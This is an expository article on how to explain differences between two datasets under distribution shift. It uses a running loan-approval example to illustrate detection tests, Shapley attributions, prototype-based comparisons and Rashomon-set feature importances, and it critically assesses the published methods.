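# Explaining how two datasets differ: prototypes, feature importances and interpretable attributes

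## Two datasets, one model and the decision to rely on it

Explaining how two datasets differ means describing the difference in terms a person can understand and check. The need arises mostly in machine learning, where a company or a hospital trains a model on one dataset and then uses it on another, from a later year or a different place. The model's accuracy on the first dataset is then no longer a safe guide to its accuracy on the second. Statistical tests can detect that the datasets differ, but to decide what to do about it, the people responsible for the model need to know what has changed.

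An invented lender has a model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan. Its analysts built and tested the model on 1,000 past applicants, whose records form the reference dataset, D. Another 1,000 people have since applied, and their records form the new dataset, D′. Each record has inputs, X, such as income, employment and length of credit history, and a correct answer, Y, which is whether the applicant repays. The lender knows Y for everyone in D but will have to wait months to learn it for D′. It can already see that the share of applicants with a short credit history has risen from 20% (200) in D to 60% (600) in D′.

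### The kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distributions that the two datasets were drawn from. Researchers usually classify shifts by which part of the relation between X and Y has changed. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the standard definitions.

In covariate shift, the frequency of the inputs, P(X), changes, while P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the inputs, stays the same. Suppose that in both datasets 95% of applicants with a long credit history repay, and 80% of those with a short one. If the share of applicants with a long history falls from 80% to 40%, overall repayment falls from 92% to 86%, although neither group has become riskier. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. For example, rents might rise, so that only 65% of short-history applicants now repay. In label shift, the frequency of the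 answers, P(Y), changes, while P(X | Y) stays the same. For example, more people might default, while the mix of incomes and credit histories stays the same among defaulters and among those who repay.

Real shifts tend to mix these types. If the credit bureau changes its file format and the lender's software misreads half of the long histories as short, the recorded share of short histories goes from 20% to 60% even though the applicants haven't changed. The "short" group now contains 200 people with short histories, who repay 80% of the time, and 400 with long histories, who repay 95% of the time. Overall, 90% of the group repays, so the relation between recorded history and repayment has changed too. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists measurement errors like this among the causes of a change in P(Y | X), along with changes in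 people's behaviour and in unrecorded factors. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in P(Y | X) are common in tables like a lender's because tables often lack a relevant variable. In image data, changes in X are more common, since people label pictures fairly consistently.

### Detecting a shift

The traditional tool is the two-sample test, which checks whether two samples could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The analyst computes a statistic that grows with the difference between the samples. For one numerical feature, this is often the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the two distributions were identical. If it falls below a threshold chosen beforehand, commonly 0.05, the analyst concludes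 that the distributions differ. Testing many features requires a stricter threshold, because every extra test is another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests.

An alternative handles all the features at once. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) analysed it in detail in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. The analyst labels every record in D with a 0 and every record in D′ with a 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part to tell the two datasets apart, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the datasets do not differ, the accuracy should stay near 50%. In the loan example, if credit history is the only difference, the best rule is to guess "new" for every short history and "reference" for every long one. That rule is right for 60% of the new applicants and 80% of the reference applicants, or 70% overall. With 1,000 held-out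 records, the standard deviation of the accuracy under pure guessing is about 1.6 percentage points, so a result of 70% leaves no real doubt that the datasets differ. Analysts often report the AUC instead, which is the probability that the classifier gives a random new record a higher score than a random reference record, with ties counting half. In this example, the AUC is also 0.70.

Detection depends heavily on the amount of new data. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, simulated shifts in two standard image collections, and their dataset classifier caught 21% of them from 100 new images and 67% from 10,000. Their best method, which runs the tests on the outputs of the model already in use, improved from 47% to 79%. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reproduced the study's detection rates for three methods with average errors of 3 to 5 percentage points.

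Yet detecting a shift gives the lender little to act on. A rise in home ownership from 20% to 60% would produce the same AUC of 0.70 as a *fall* in short credit histories from 60% to 20%. A p-value also doesn't measure harm. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Rabanser and colleagues found that the sixes in the training set differ from those in the test set with a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The training sixes lean slightly to the right, and the researchers' check classed the shift as harmless. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which the p-values for the most predictive features stayed well above 0.05 while the model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. Another monitor in the same simulation, which watched 22 features, raised occasional alarms from sampling noise before any drift had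 begun. A pure concept shift doesn't change unlabelled data at all, as *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed for credit-risk monitoring.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

Most work on explaining machine learning concerns single predictions. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that her eight months of credit history counted against her, and that she would have qualified with three years. This explanation is useful to her but nearly useless for comparing D with D′, because an identical applicant in the reference data would have received the same one. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024), in *What is different between these datasets?*, add the practical objection that nobody can read an explanation for each record and assemble a coherent account of the whole. A dataset-level explanation describes all the records together, for example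 "short credit histories are three times as common as before".

Two ideas from the study of single predictions do carry over, but both need some care. Feature importance measures how much a model's predictions depend on one input feature. A common way to compute it is to shuffle that feature's values among the applicants, credit history for example, and record how far the model's accuracy falls. The result depends on the data as well as the model. Shuffling changes the credit-history entry of about 32% of applicants in D, where most people have a long history, and about 48% in D′. The feature can therefore come out as more important in the new data even though the model hasn't changed.

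The Shapley value splits a total change among several factors. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a coalition's gains among its members. Suppose the lender's model approves 90% of applicants with a long history, 50% of those with a short history and a steady job, and 10% of those with a short history and no steady job. Suppose also, as a second change for this calculation only, that the share of short-history applicants without a steady job has risen from 25% to 50%. The lender can calculate how many approvals each combination of the two changes would give.

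| Share with a short history | Share of these without a steady job | Approvals per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (as in D) | 25% (as in D) | 800 |
| 60% (as in D′) | 25% (as in D) | 600 |
| 20% (as in D) | 50% (as in D′) | 780 |
| 60% (as in D′) | 50% (as in D′) | 540 |

Approvals fall by 260 in all. The change in credit history lowers approvals by 200 (800 to 600) if it comes first and by 240 (780 to 540) if it comes after the change in employment. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, a loss of 220. The change in employment lowers approvals by 20 if it comes first and by 60 if it comes second, an average of 40. The two averages add up to the full 260. With more factors, the analyst averages over every combination of the others, and the number of combinations doubles with each factor added.

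*ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to changes in a model's average prediction, also using loan approval as an example. Its factors are conditional shares, such as the share without a steady job among those with a short history, because an analyst can change one conditional share without changing the others. The shares of separate groups in the whole population must add up to 100%, so raising one means choosing, more or less arbitrarily, which others to reduce, and the Shapley values then depend on that choice. Even a calculation that avoids this choice explains only the 260 lost approvals. It doesn't show whether those refusals were mistakes, which depends on who would have repaid.

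### What the owner of the model can do

The lender has roughly five options:

- Use the model as before, if its predictions for short-history applicants are good enough.
- Restrict it, for instance to applicants with long histories, and send the other 600 to a loan officer.
- Collect labels, meaning correct answers for a sample of D′, and measure the accuracy directly.
- Repair the data, if the change comes from something like the misread file.
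- Retrain the model, on new records or on old ones reweighted to resemble the new population.

Which response makes sense depends on what has changed, so an explanation has practical value. Cai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts employment with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where its training data come from, and 61% in Maryland. If Maryland simply has more of the people whose employment the model already predicted badly, reweighting the West Virginia records could be enough. If people with the same characteristics find work at different rates in the two states, the analysts need labels from Maryland or additional features that account for the difference. If Maryland has groups that hardly appear in the West Virginia data, the analysts need to survey those groups and retrain the model.

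Labels are the most direct evidence but often the slowest to arrive. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested an alarm based on falling precision. With instant labels, the alarm went off soon after the decline began. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental-health outcomes, it never went off within the simulated period. Labels for loan repayment have similar delays.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US banking agencies, describes monitoring as a check on whether a model still performs as expected when clients, data or markets change. It mentions overlays (corrections to the model's output), adjustment, recalibration and redevelopment as possible responses, but sets no enforceable standard for choosing among them.

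### From detecting shifts to explaining them

For a long time, explaining how two datasets differ was a by-product of detecting that they do. Lopez-Paz and Oquab pointed out in 2016 that an analyst can inspect a dataset classifier to see which features and records separate the two samples, and Rabanser and colleagues used their classifier to pick out the most unusual images, but both papers were mainly about tests. Zhu, Liang and Zou (2022), in *GSCLIP*, proposed "dataset explanation" as a task in its own right, with sentences describing how two sets of images differ. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, observed that the usual practice for tables was still to compare the average of each feature, which can miss a good deal and becomes unreadable with hundreds of columns. Practice has lagged behind theory, and Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026),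 in *dashi*, still see a lack of accessible software for analysing shifts.

Researchers disagree on what an explanation should consist of. Babbar and colleagues offer three types for different kinds of data. The first shows representative examples and reports which dataset has more records like each of them. The second contrasts which features matter for the task in D and in D′, and identifies the records responsible for the contrast. The third, for text, lists named attributes, such as formal language or a neutral tone, with their frequency in each dataset. Kulinski and Inouye define an explanation as an understandable rule that turns the records of D into records like those of D′. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) instead explain the change in the model's performance, using Shapley values to divide it among the underlying shifts.

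Three disputes underlie these proposals. One is whether a difference in the data matters to the model. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that alarms should separate harmful shifts from benign ones, since needless alarms are wasteful, and that classifying shifts as covariate or label shift doesn't make this distinction. Babbar and colleagues deliberately designed most of their methods to work without a model, because people also compare datasets for other reasons, such as checking synthetic records against real ones.

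An explanation may also be unfaithful or incomplete. It is faithful to the degree that the datasets really have the differences it reports, and complete to the degree that it covers all the differences between them, or all of a measured change. In the Shapley example, an explanation that mentioned only credit history would be faithful but incomplete, because it would account for 220 of the 260 lost approvals and leave out the change in employment.

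The remaining dispute is whether seeing such explanations helps people judge when to rely on a model. Kulinski and Inouye, for instance, treat a rule that moves fewer features as easier to understand. They left out tests with people, which they considered too expensive and too dependent on context.

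## Explaining a shift by representative examples

The lender's table has columns with plain meanings, so its analysts can learn a lot from shares and averages. Averages are much less useful for photographs, recordings or heart signals. As Williamson and Henderson (2020) point out in *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets*, the mean and standard deviation of each pixel in a collection of images reveal little about what the images show. But people can judge a single picture or loan application quickly, so a few well-chosen examples can represent a dataset that is too large to read. An explanation then takes the form "D′ contains fewer records like this one".

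The simplest way to get such cases is to draw them at random. But a given record may not resemble anything in a random sample, and this is more likely when records have many features or fall into many separate groups. Researchers have therefore looked for examples, usually called prototypes or exemplars, that together match the whole distribution as closely as possible.

### Examples that match a distribution

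The usual measure of a match is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It relies on a kernel, k(a, b), a function that is large when two records are similar and small when they are not. For a dataset of n records x, and prototypes u with weights w that add up to 1, the square of the MMD is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ k(uᵢ, uⱼ) − (2/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ k(xᵢ, uⱼ)

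The three terms are the average similarity of the records to each other, the average similarity of the prototypes to each other, and twice the average similarity between records and prototypes. The choice of prototypes does not affect the first term. A good set of prototypes closely resembles the data, with as little similarity as possible among the prototypes themselves, which discourages near-duplicates.

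Suppose the lender looks only at credit history, and k is 1 for two applicants with the same length of history (long or short) and 0 otherwise. In D, where 80% of applicants have a long history, a single long-history prototype gives a squared MMD of 0.68 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.08. One long-history and one short-history prototype with equal weights give 0.68 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.18, which is worse because they overstate the share of short histories. MMD-critic (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) uses equal weights, so it needs five prototypes (four long, one short) to reach zero. ProtoDash, a later method, allows unequal weights and needs only two, weighted 0.8 and 0.2.

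Trying every possible set of prototypes would take far too long, so MMD-critic uses a greedy search, as *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes. The search starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the record that lowers MMD² the most. MMD-critic then adds "criticisms", the records that the prototypes represent worst. To find them, it subtracts each record's average similarity to the prototypes from its average similarity to the data. With a single long-history prototype in the loan example, this gives 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for a long-history applicant and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for a short-history one, so the criticism would be someone with a short history.

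These methods summarise one dataset. Running them separately on D and D′ and comparing the results can mislead, because the exemplars can differ even when both datasets come from the same distribution. Williamson and Henderson showed this with portraits of female students from American yearbooks. They drew two random samples of 250 portraits from the 1990s and two more from the 2000s, and chose exemplars for each sample separately from a pool of 15,367 portraits. The two samples from the 1990s had no exemplar in common, and one of them shared its highest-weighted portrait with both samples from the 2000s.

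They fix this by choosing one set of exemplars for all the datasets and letting only the weights differ. For the lender, the exemplars would be an applicant with a long history and one with a short history, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 in D and 0.4 and 0.6 in D′. The short-history applicant's weight has tripled, so the lender should test its model on people like her first. With shared exemplars, yearbook samples from the same decade received similar weights. Between decades, the weights of portraits with straight hair rose and those of portraits with wavy hair and fringes fell. This result is more convincing because each decade has two samples, and the difference between their weights indicates how much the weights vary by chance.

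A shared set of exemplars has to represent all the datasets, so it fits each one a little less well than a set chosen for that dataset alone. When Williamson and Henderson split the whole collection into twelve decades, the average date of the exemplars, weighted for each decade, was pulled towards the 1940s and 1950s every time.

An example can represent a dataset without distinguishing it from another. A long-history applicant is typical of D, but 400 of the new applicants also have long histories. *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification* (2018) therefore adds a second term to the objective, so that prototypes should be close in MMD to their own group of documents and far from the other groups. In the paper's tests, MMD-critic did markedly worse at comparison without this term. Babbar and colleagues have one method that starts from representative examples and another that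 looks for distinguishing ones.

### Prototypes from one dataset

The analyst first chooses prototypes for the reference dataset, D. A domain expert can pick them by hand, a clustering algorithm can supply them as cluster centres, or a neural network can learn them. The analyst then assigns every record in D and the other dataset, D′, to its nearest prototype. The records assigned to a prototype form its neighbourhood, and the analyst uses two numbers to measure how that neighbourhood differs between D and D′.

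The neighbourhood share difference (NSPD, from "neighboring sample proportion difference") is the share of D in the neighbourhood minus the share of D′. The neighbourhood distance difference (NSDD) is the average distance from the prototype to its neighbours in D minus the same average in D′.

In the lender example, suppose one prototype has one year of credit history, the other has five, and distance is measured in months of history. Half of the short-history applicants in D have 6 months and half have 18, while in D′ half have 2 and half have 22. Suppose also that the long-history applicants are on average 20 months from their prototype in both datasets.

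| Prototype | Share of D | Share of D′ | NSPD | Average distance in D | Average distance in D′ | NSDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year of history | 20% | 60% | −40 points | 6 months | 10 months | −4 months |
| 5 years of history | 80% | 40% | +40 points | 20 months | 20 months | 0 |

The NSPD shows that short histories have become far more common. The NSDD shows that the new short-history applicants are also less like the prototype than the old ones were. Comparing averages would miss this change, because the average short history is 12 months in both datasets. But the NSDD doesn't show the direction of the difference, so it would also be −4 months if every new short-history applicant had exactly 2 months. The NSPDs always add up to zero, so the +40 for long histories follows from the −40 for short ones.

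Because the prototypes come from D, a kind of record that exists only in D′ has no prototype of its own. If the lender started receiving applications from companies, the method would assign each company to the nearest individual. The analyst might notice larger distances but would have to look at the records to find out why.

Babbar and colleagues first applied the method to Adult, a table of US census records, with men as D and women as D′. They built nine prototypes by combining the men's 10th, 50th and 90th percentile values for age and years of education. A small decision tree then predicted whether each prototype earned at least $50,000. The average distances were similar for men and women, but the shares differed greatly. Relatively few women resembled the prototype of a middle-aged, high-earning graduate.

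That result is easy to understand and check, but it depends on how the features are scaled. Babbar and colleagues divided age and education by their standard deviations among the men and left income as 0 or 1. Crossing the $50,000 line therefore counts as much as a difference of one standard deviation in age, and a different scaling could move people from one neighbourhood to another.

With dozens of columns, a prototype becomes as hard to read as any other record. Babbar and colleagues' answer is the partial prototype, which shows only the K most relevant features. A relevant feature should have similar values throughout the neighbourhood and should matter to the prediction, both for the prototype and for its neighbours. Their rule scores a feature by comparing the prototype with one neighbour:

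score = c₁ × |difference in importance rank| + c₂ × average importance rank + c₃ × |difference in value|

Rank 1 is the most important feature, and a lower score is better. The analyst sets the weights c₁, c₂ and c₃, averages the scores over nearby records in each dataset, adds the two averages, and keeps the K features with the lowest totals. Suppose all three weights are 1. Credit history ranks first for the prototype and second for a neighbour, with values 0.1 apart on a standardised scale. Its rank difference of 1, mean rank of 1.5 and value difference of 0.1 add up to a score of 2.6. Income has the opposite ranks and values 0.9 apart, so it scores 3.4. The number of dependants ranks eighth for both, with identical values, so it scores 8. With K = 1, the analyst would show credit history.

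The weights trade off importance against stability. When Babbar and colleagues varied them, features of greater average importance also tended to vary more within a neighbourhood. Without labels, an analyst can set c₁ and c₂ to zero and rank features by stability alone. A column with the same value for every applicant would then get a perfect score, although it is useless for describing one group.

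One test of partial prototypes used HELOC, a set of credit reports on about 12,000 people, split by whether an external risk score was above 70. One prototype had a single satisfactory account, one account that had been more than 60 days overdue, seven months of history and no instalment loans. Such profiles were less common among people with scores of 70 or below. Another prototype had one account at least 60 days overdue and 97 accounts at least 90 days overdue, which is impossible because those 97 would also be at least 60 days overdue. Either the published table has an error or the cluster centre matches no real person, and an analyst would need to look at real records nearby to find out.

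Babbar and colleagues also checked how well the selected features preserve the neighbourhoods. The features varied less around each prototype than randomly chosen ones did, but this follows almost directly from selecting them for low variation. In a more informative test, they took random sets of three records and checked whether their order was the same with the selected features as with all of them. The agreement fell as K became smaller, so shorter descriptions were less accurate.

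The third test of neighbourhoods compared real pulse signals with synthetic ones. The real set had 16,058 recordings of 25 seconds from smartwatch wearers, labelled for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The synthetic set had 3,000 signals of 30 seconds, produced by the simulator NeuroKit2. Raw signals are hard to compare point by point, so Babbar and colleagues trained an encoder, a neural network that converts each signal into a list of numbers, to reconstruct the real signals and detect atrial fibrillation. They then measured distances between those lists, which are points in a latent space.

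The NSDDs were small, which Babbar and colleagues took to mean that the simulator's signals are about as close to the prototypes as real ones are. Three prototypes had large NSPDs. The simulator produced too few signals like two of them, which had irregular noise, and too many like the third. They suggested adding more varied noise to the synthetic signals.

Two features of the set-up weaken the result. The encoder was trained on real data and one medical task, so it may miss differences that matter for neither. Also, each signal has 2,400 steps, but these cover 25 seconds in the real data and 30 seconds in the synthetic data. A synthetic pulse would therefore appear 20% faster in the encoder's input than a real pulse of the same rate, so part of the reported difference could come from the file format.

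### Prototypes from both datasets

To find examples that distinguish the datasets, Babbar and colleagues adapt ProtoPNet, a 2019 neural network that classifies an image by comparing its parts with learned prototypes. ProtoPNet normally learns to recognise objects such as bird species. Here it learns to classify images by dataset, and its prototypes serve as examples that explain its decisions. It learns some prototypes for D and others for D′, and a person compares the two sets.

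Training minimises a sum of several penalties, called losses. The cross-entropy loss penalises wrong guesses about which dataset a record came from. The clustering loss pulls each record towards at least one prototype of its own dataset, and the separation loss pushes it away from the other dataset's prototypes.

These losses suffice for datasets with one kind of content but can fail on varied ones. If D contains desks, pencils and telephones, the network could satisfy the losses by matching everything in D to one prototype, which would not summarize D. For such data, Babbar and colleagues use another clustering loss, which widens the gap between a record's similarity to its best prototype and its average similarity to all of them, so that each record has a clear match.

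Training also uses a contrastive loss. The software makes two altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping it differently, and calculates how strongly each version matches every prototype. Training makes these patterns of matches more alike for versions of the same image and less alike for versions of different images. None of this requires object labels.

One proposed measure of how well a set of prototypes represents the data is the area under the coverage curve (AUCC). For each prototype, the analyst ranks all records by similarity to it. At a cut-off of 90%, a record is covered if it is among the most similar 10% for at least one prototype. The analyst calculates the share of records covered at every cut-off from 0% to 100% and takes the area under the resulting curve, which is at most 100.

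The score rises almost automatically with the number of prototypes. A single prototype covers 10% of the records at a cut-off of 90% and 50% at a cut-off of 50%, so its score is always about 50, even if the example is unusual. If m prototypes ranked the records in unrelated orders, their expected score would be 100 × m/(m + 1), or 87.5 for seven prototypes and 99.8 for 400. Babbar and colleagues acknowledge that an unreasonably large number of prototypes can maximise the score, as can a network that matches every record to a prototype regardless of content. They advise reading the score alongside pictures of the neighbourhoods and point out that their additional losses discourage indiscriminate matching.

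#### Human and machine speech

The first test used 928 recordings of 24 people, who spoke two sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices. A speech generator with 58 artificial voices produced 864 recordings of the same sentences. Babbar and colleagues found the human and generated recordings hard to tell apart by ear and did not know beforehand what differences to expect. This made the test fairer than one in which the researchers had introduced a known difference.

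The network learned four half-second prototypes for the human speech and three for the machine speech. Some of the human prototypes were silent, because the human recordings tended to begin with a pause, while the machine recordings started at once. The machine speech also had more regular peaks and more gradual changes in loudness. Babbar and colleagues concluded that people tend to wait before they speak, and suggested adding random pauses to the generated speech. But the pause could just as well reflect when someone pressed the record button, in which case it is a real difference between the datasets but not between how people and machines speak.

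The coverage score of 87.1 is slightly below the 87.5 expected from seven prototypes with unrelated rankings, so it isn't evidence of good coverage.

#### Mammograms of different density

Doctors could make a similar comparison before using a cancer-risk model on a new group of patients, since younger women tend to have denser breast tissue. Babbar and colleagues built two datasets of 48,899 mammograms each. D had 27,224 images of dense tissue (category three), and D′ had the same number of images of much less dense tissue (category one). The remaining 21,675 images in each dataset came from category two. Using four prototypes per dataset, they identified density as the main difference and noticed that less dense breasts tended to be larger.

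They repeated the analysis on five bootstrapped versions of the data, each made by drawing patients at random with replacement. They reached the same conclusion each time, although in one version the network found only three distinct prototypes for D. The people reading the prototypes had planted the difference themselves, so it is unclear how easily someone else would have reached that conclusion.

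Babbar and colleagues also report that the two datasets were well separated in the latent space despite the shared category, which is harder to explain. If the category-two images were assigned at random, density could not distinguish those in one dataset from those in the other. A classifier that used density alone could be right at most about 78% of the time, by correctly classifying every image in categories one and three and half of the rest. A cleaner separation would suggest that the network had also used something else, perhaps details of images or patients from its training data.

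#### Office and home objects

Office-Home contains photographs, drawings and other pictures of everyday objects. D had 7,101 images of 30 office objects, such as printers and rulers, and D′ had 8,487 images of 35 home objects, such as kettles and candles. The network learned 200 prototypes for each dataset, covering all 30 office objects and 34 of the 35 home objects. The same art styles appeared in both sets of prototypes, so Babbar and colleagues correctly concluded that style did not distinguish the datasets.

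Random sampling would do about as well on this count. If every object had the same number of images, 200 random pictures from each dataset would miss an average of 0.14 of the 65 objects. A test with 40 prototypes per dataset would have been more demanding, and 400 pictures are a lot to look through. The coverage score was 95, again below the 99.8 expected from unrelated rankings, probably because many of the prototypes resembled each other.

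### Prototypes that both datasets can share

A classifier trained to tell datasets apart need not learn what they have in common. In *Prototype-based Dataset Comparison*, Van Noord (2023) instead learns a single pool of 8,192 prototypes from all the images together, without dataset labels. His module, ProtoSim, replaces the network's description of each part of an image with the most similar prototype. Training favours prototypes that help to distinguish individual images. The analyst then counts how often each prototype occurs in each dataset. Van Noord calls a prototype dataset-specific if more than 95% of its occurrences are in one dataset, and shared otherwise.

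He tested this on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million training images, and PASS, an alternative with about 1.4 million images that its designers meant to contain no people. As expected, prototypes showing people occurred almost entirely in ImageNet. The exceptions led him to images in PASS of a man with a beach ball photographed from behind, a faded Polaroid of a person, and some nude statues. He also found that PASS has many more landscapes, while ImageNet concentrates on objects, so the datasets differ in much more than whether they show people.

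Learning prototypes jointly from both datasets also helps show what one of them lacks. A summary of PASS alone may have no prototype showing people because the method missed them. The evidence that people are absent from PASS is much stronger if the jointly learned prototypes include one showing people, and it occurs in ImageNet but hardly ever in PASS.

### Whether people see the same similarities

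All the learned prototypes depend on the assumption that records close together in the latent space also look alike to a person. If they don't, the user may draw the wrong conclusion about what has become more common, even if the shares are correct. For example, nearly all the matches for Van Noord's sports prototype were ImageNet pictures with people in them, but its only two matches in PASS showed a field and a ball without people. A user who had seen only the ImageNet pictures might have described the prototype as "people playing sport".

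Van Noord accepts that a person always has to infer what a prototype stands for. He suggests looking at attention maps, which highlight the parts of each image that match the prototype. For a prototype found mostly in pictures of people in swimwear or short skirts, the maps highlighted bare arms and legs much more than the rest of the body, which narrowed down its meaning.

Babbar and colleagues also concede that their prototypes are "not guaranteed to be absolutely faithful". Some neighbourhoods in Office-Home contained different objects in the same art style, so a user could not tell whether the prototype represented the object or the style. To address this, the researchers displayed the ten nearest records for a selection of prototypes from the speech, mammogram and Office-Home tests, and judged most of the neighbourhoods to be coherent. They advised users to make the same check before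 acting on an explanation. The advice is sensible, but the researchers were judging their own results and knew what the datasets contained. A stronger test would show a prototype to people who had never seen the data and ask them to pick out its neighbours from a mixture of records.

The network's earlier training also matters. Van Noord built ProtoSim on a network already trained on ImageNet, one of the two datasets he was comparing. He noticed no resulting distortion but called for further investigation. He chose this network because a simple classifier using the prototypes learned from both datasets recognised 53.2% of ImageNet images when the underlying network was trained on ImageNet, and 15.9% when it was trained on PASS.

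### How many prototypes to use

The number of prototypes can change the explanation even if every neighbourhood is sensible. With one prototype, the lender would find an NSPD of zero, because every applicant in both datasets would be that prototype's neighbour. With two, the lender finds the 40-point rise in short histories. Suppose, as in the Shapley calculation, that the share of short-history applicants who have no steady job has also risen from 25% to 50%. With a separate prototype for them, the lender would see that short-history applicants with a steady job have risen from 15% to 30% of all applicants, and those without one from 5% to 30%. With only two prototypes, the lender would miss the sixfold growth in the second group, whose applications the model mostly rejects.

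Babbar and colleagues describe choosing the number of prototypes as a trade-off. A prototype represents a small neighbourhood more faithfully, but small neighbourhoods require more prototypes, which makes the explanation longer. For tables, they recommend estimating the number of groups from a two-dimensional map of the data made with a program called PaCMAP. For images and sound, they recommend starting with many prototypes and reducing the number when duplicates appear. Extra prototypes add little computing time, so an analyst can try several numbers and see which conclusions stay the same. They acknowledge that the map may distort data with very many dimensions, so agreement between several runs is probably a safer guide.

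Babbar and colleagues don't use prototypes for text, because they see no clear meaning in the distance between two sentences. *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification* selected whole documents as prototypes, but a reader would still have to work out which of a document's properties, such as its topic, tone or length, made it typical.

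## Explaining a shift by which features matter

Prototypes show which kinds of record have become more or less common, but not whether a feature such as credit history has become more or less important. For that, the lender has to compare feature importances in D and D′. It can train a separate model on each dataset and compare the features that the two models depend on, to check whether credit history still predicts repayment as well as it did. Or it can keep its existing model and compare how much each feature contributes to the predictions for old and new applicants, to check whether credit history now has more effect on those predictions. The results of the two comparisons can disagree.

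Both often use SHAP, a group of methods that apply Shapley values to single predictions. The factors are the features, and the amount divided among them is the gap between the prediction for one record and the model's average prediction. Suppose the lender's model uses only credit history, and its predictions match the repayment rates in D: 95% for a long history and 80% for a short one, with an average of 92%. Credit history then contributes +3 points to the prediction for a long-history applicant and −12 points for a short-history one. These contributions are called attributions. Their average size, ignoring sign, is a common measure of a feature's importance in a whole dataset. For credit history in D, it is 4.8 points, from 800 applicants at 3 points and 200 at 12.

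The table shows how this number would change under a covariate shift and under a concept shift. The new model's attributions start from its own average prediction.

| What changes in D′ | Importance in the existing model | Importance in a new model trained on D′ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Short histories rise from 20% to 60% of applicants | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| Repayment among short-history applicants falls from 80% to 65% | 4.8 | 9.6 |

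The existing model gives no sign of the fall in repayment, because its inputs are the same as before. The new model's importances change in both cases, so comparing separately trained models isn't enough to tell which kind of shift has occurred.

### Importance across many good models

Comparing one model trained on D with one trained on D′ can mislead, because several models may predict equally well while using different features. If income and credit history carry much the same information, a few training records may determine which of them a decision tree uses. An analyst could then mistake a chance difference between the models for a difference between the datasets.

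Babbar and colleagues therefore average over the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given class that is nearly as good as the best one:

R = { f : loss(f) ≤ lowest loss + ε }

The loss is the model's average error on the dataset plus a penalty for complexity, such as the number of leaves in a tree. The analyst chooses the tolerance, ε. If the best tree has a loss of 0.20 and ε is 0.01, the set contains all trees with a loss of at most 0.21.

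The full procedure, which builds on the Rashomon Importance Distribution of Donnelly and colleagues (2023), has four steps:

1. Draw many bootstrap samples from the dataset.
2. Find the Rashomon set for each sample.
3. Calculate SHAP values for each record under every model in these sets, or under a random selection if there are too many.
4. Average the values within each set, and then across the samples.

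Each record has an importance vector, with one number per feature. Averaging these vectors over all records gives the importances for the whole dataset. A model that belongs to the Rashomon sets of many samples counts several times, so models that don't depend on a few particular records have more influence on the importances.

In the last step, the published formula averages signed attributions, so positive and negative values can cancel. In the loan example, credit history is the only feature in use, yet its average attribution is zero because 800 × 3 − 200 × 12 = 0. Averaging absolute values avoids this, but the formula is given with no mention of the problem. Anyone repeating the method would first have to decide which average to use.

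The method also requires feature importances for each record, so shuffling a feature won't work, because it gives only one number for the whole dataset. Each feature must also be meaningful on its own, which is why Babbar and colleagues recommend the method for tables and not for image pixels.

### Finding the records behind a difference

Once the lender knows that the two sets of importances differ, it will want to know which applicants are responsible. Babbar and colleagues look for the K records in D′ whose removal would bring the importances of D′ closest to those of D, measured by the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two vectors. Trying every set of K records is infeasible, since there are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 records out of 1,000.

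The shortcut is to train a dataset classifier, here a logistic regression, on each record's importance vector instead of the record, and then estimate how much worse the classifier would become without each record. The influential examples are the records whose removal would worsen it most. Without them, the importance vectors from the two datasets should be harder to tell apart.

Retraining the classifier once for each record would be slow, so they estimate the effect with an influence function, a technique that Koh and Liang adapted for machine learning in 2017. The score for a record z is

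I(z) = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇L(zⱼ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the classifier's loss on one record, and the sum runs over n test records. The gradient ∇L(z) is the direction in parameter space in which the loss on z rises fastest. Training on z pushes the parameters the other way, so removing z lets them move in the gradient's direction. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse converts the removal of that push into an estimated change in the parameters. The test records' gradients convert this change into a change in the test loss. A positive score means that removing z would increase the test loss, making the datasets harder to tell apart.

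This reading of the sign fits the purpose of the method, and the appendix of the published paper confirms it. But the next equation in the paper defines the score as the loss *before* removal minus the loss after it, which reverses the sign. A programmer who followed this equation and took the highest scores would remove the records that blur the difference between the datasets and keep the ones that cause it. The text also calls the chosen records the "most detrimental" to the classifier, when they are the most helpful.

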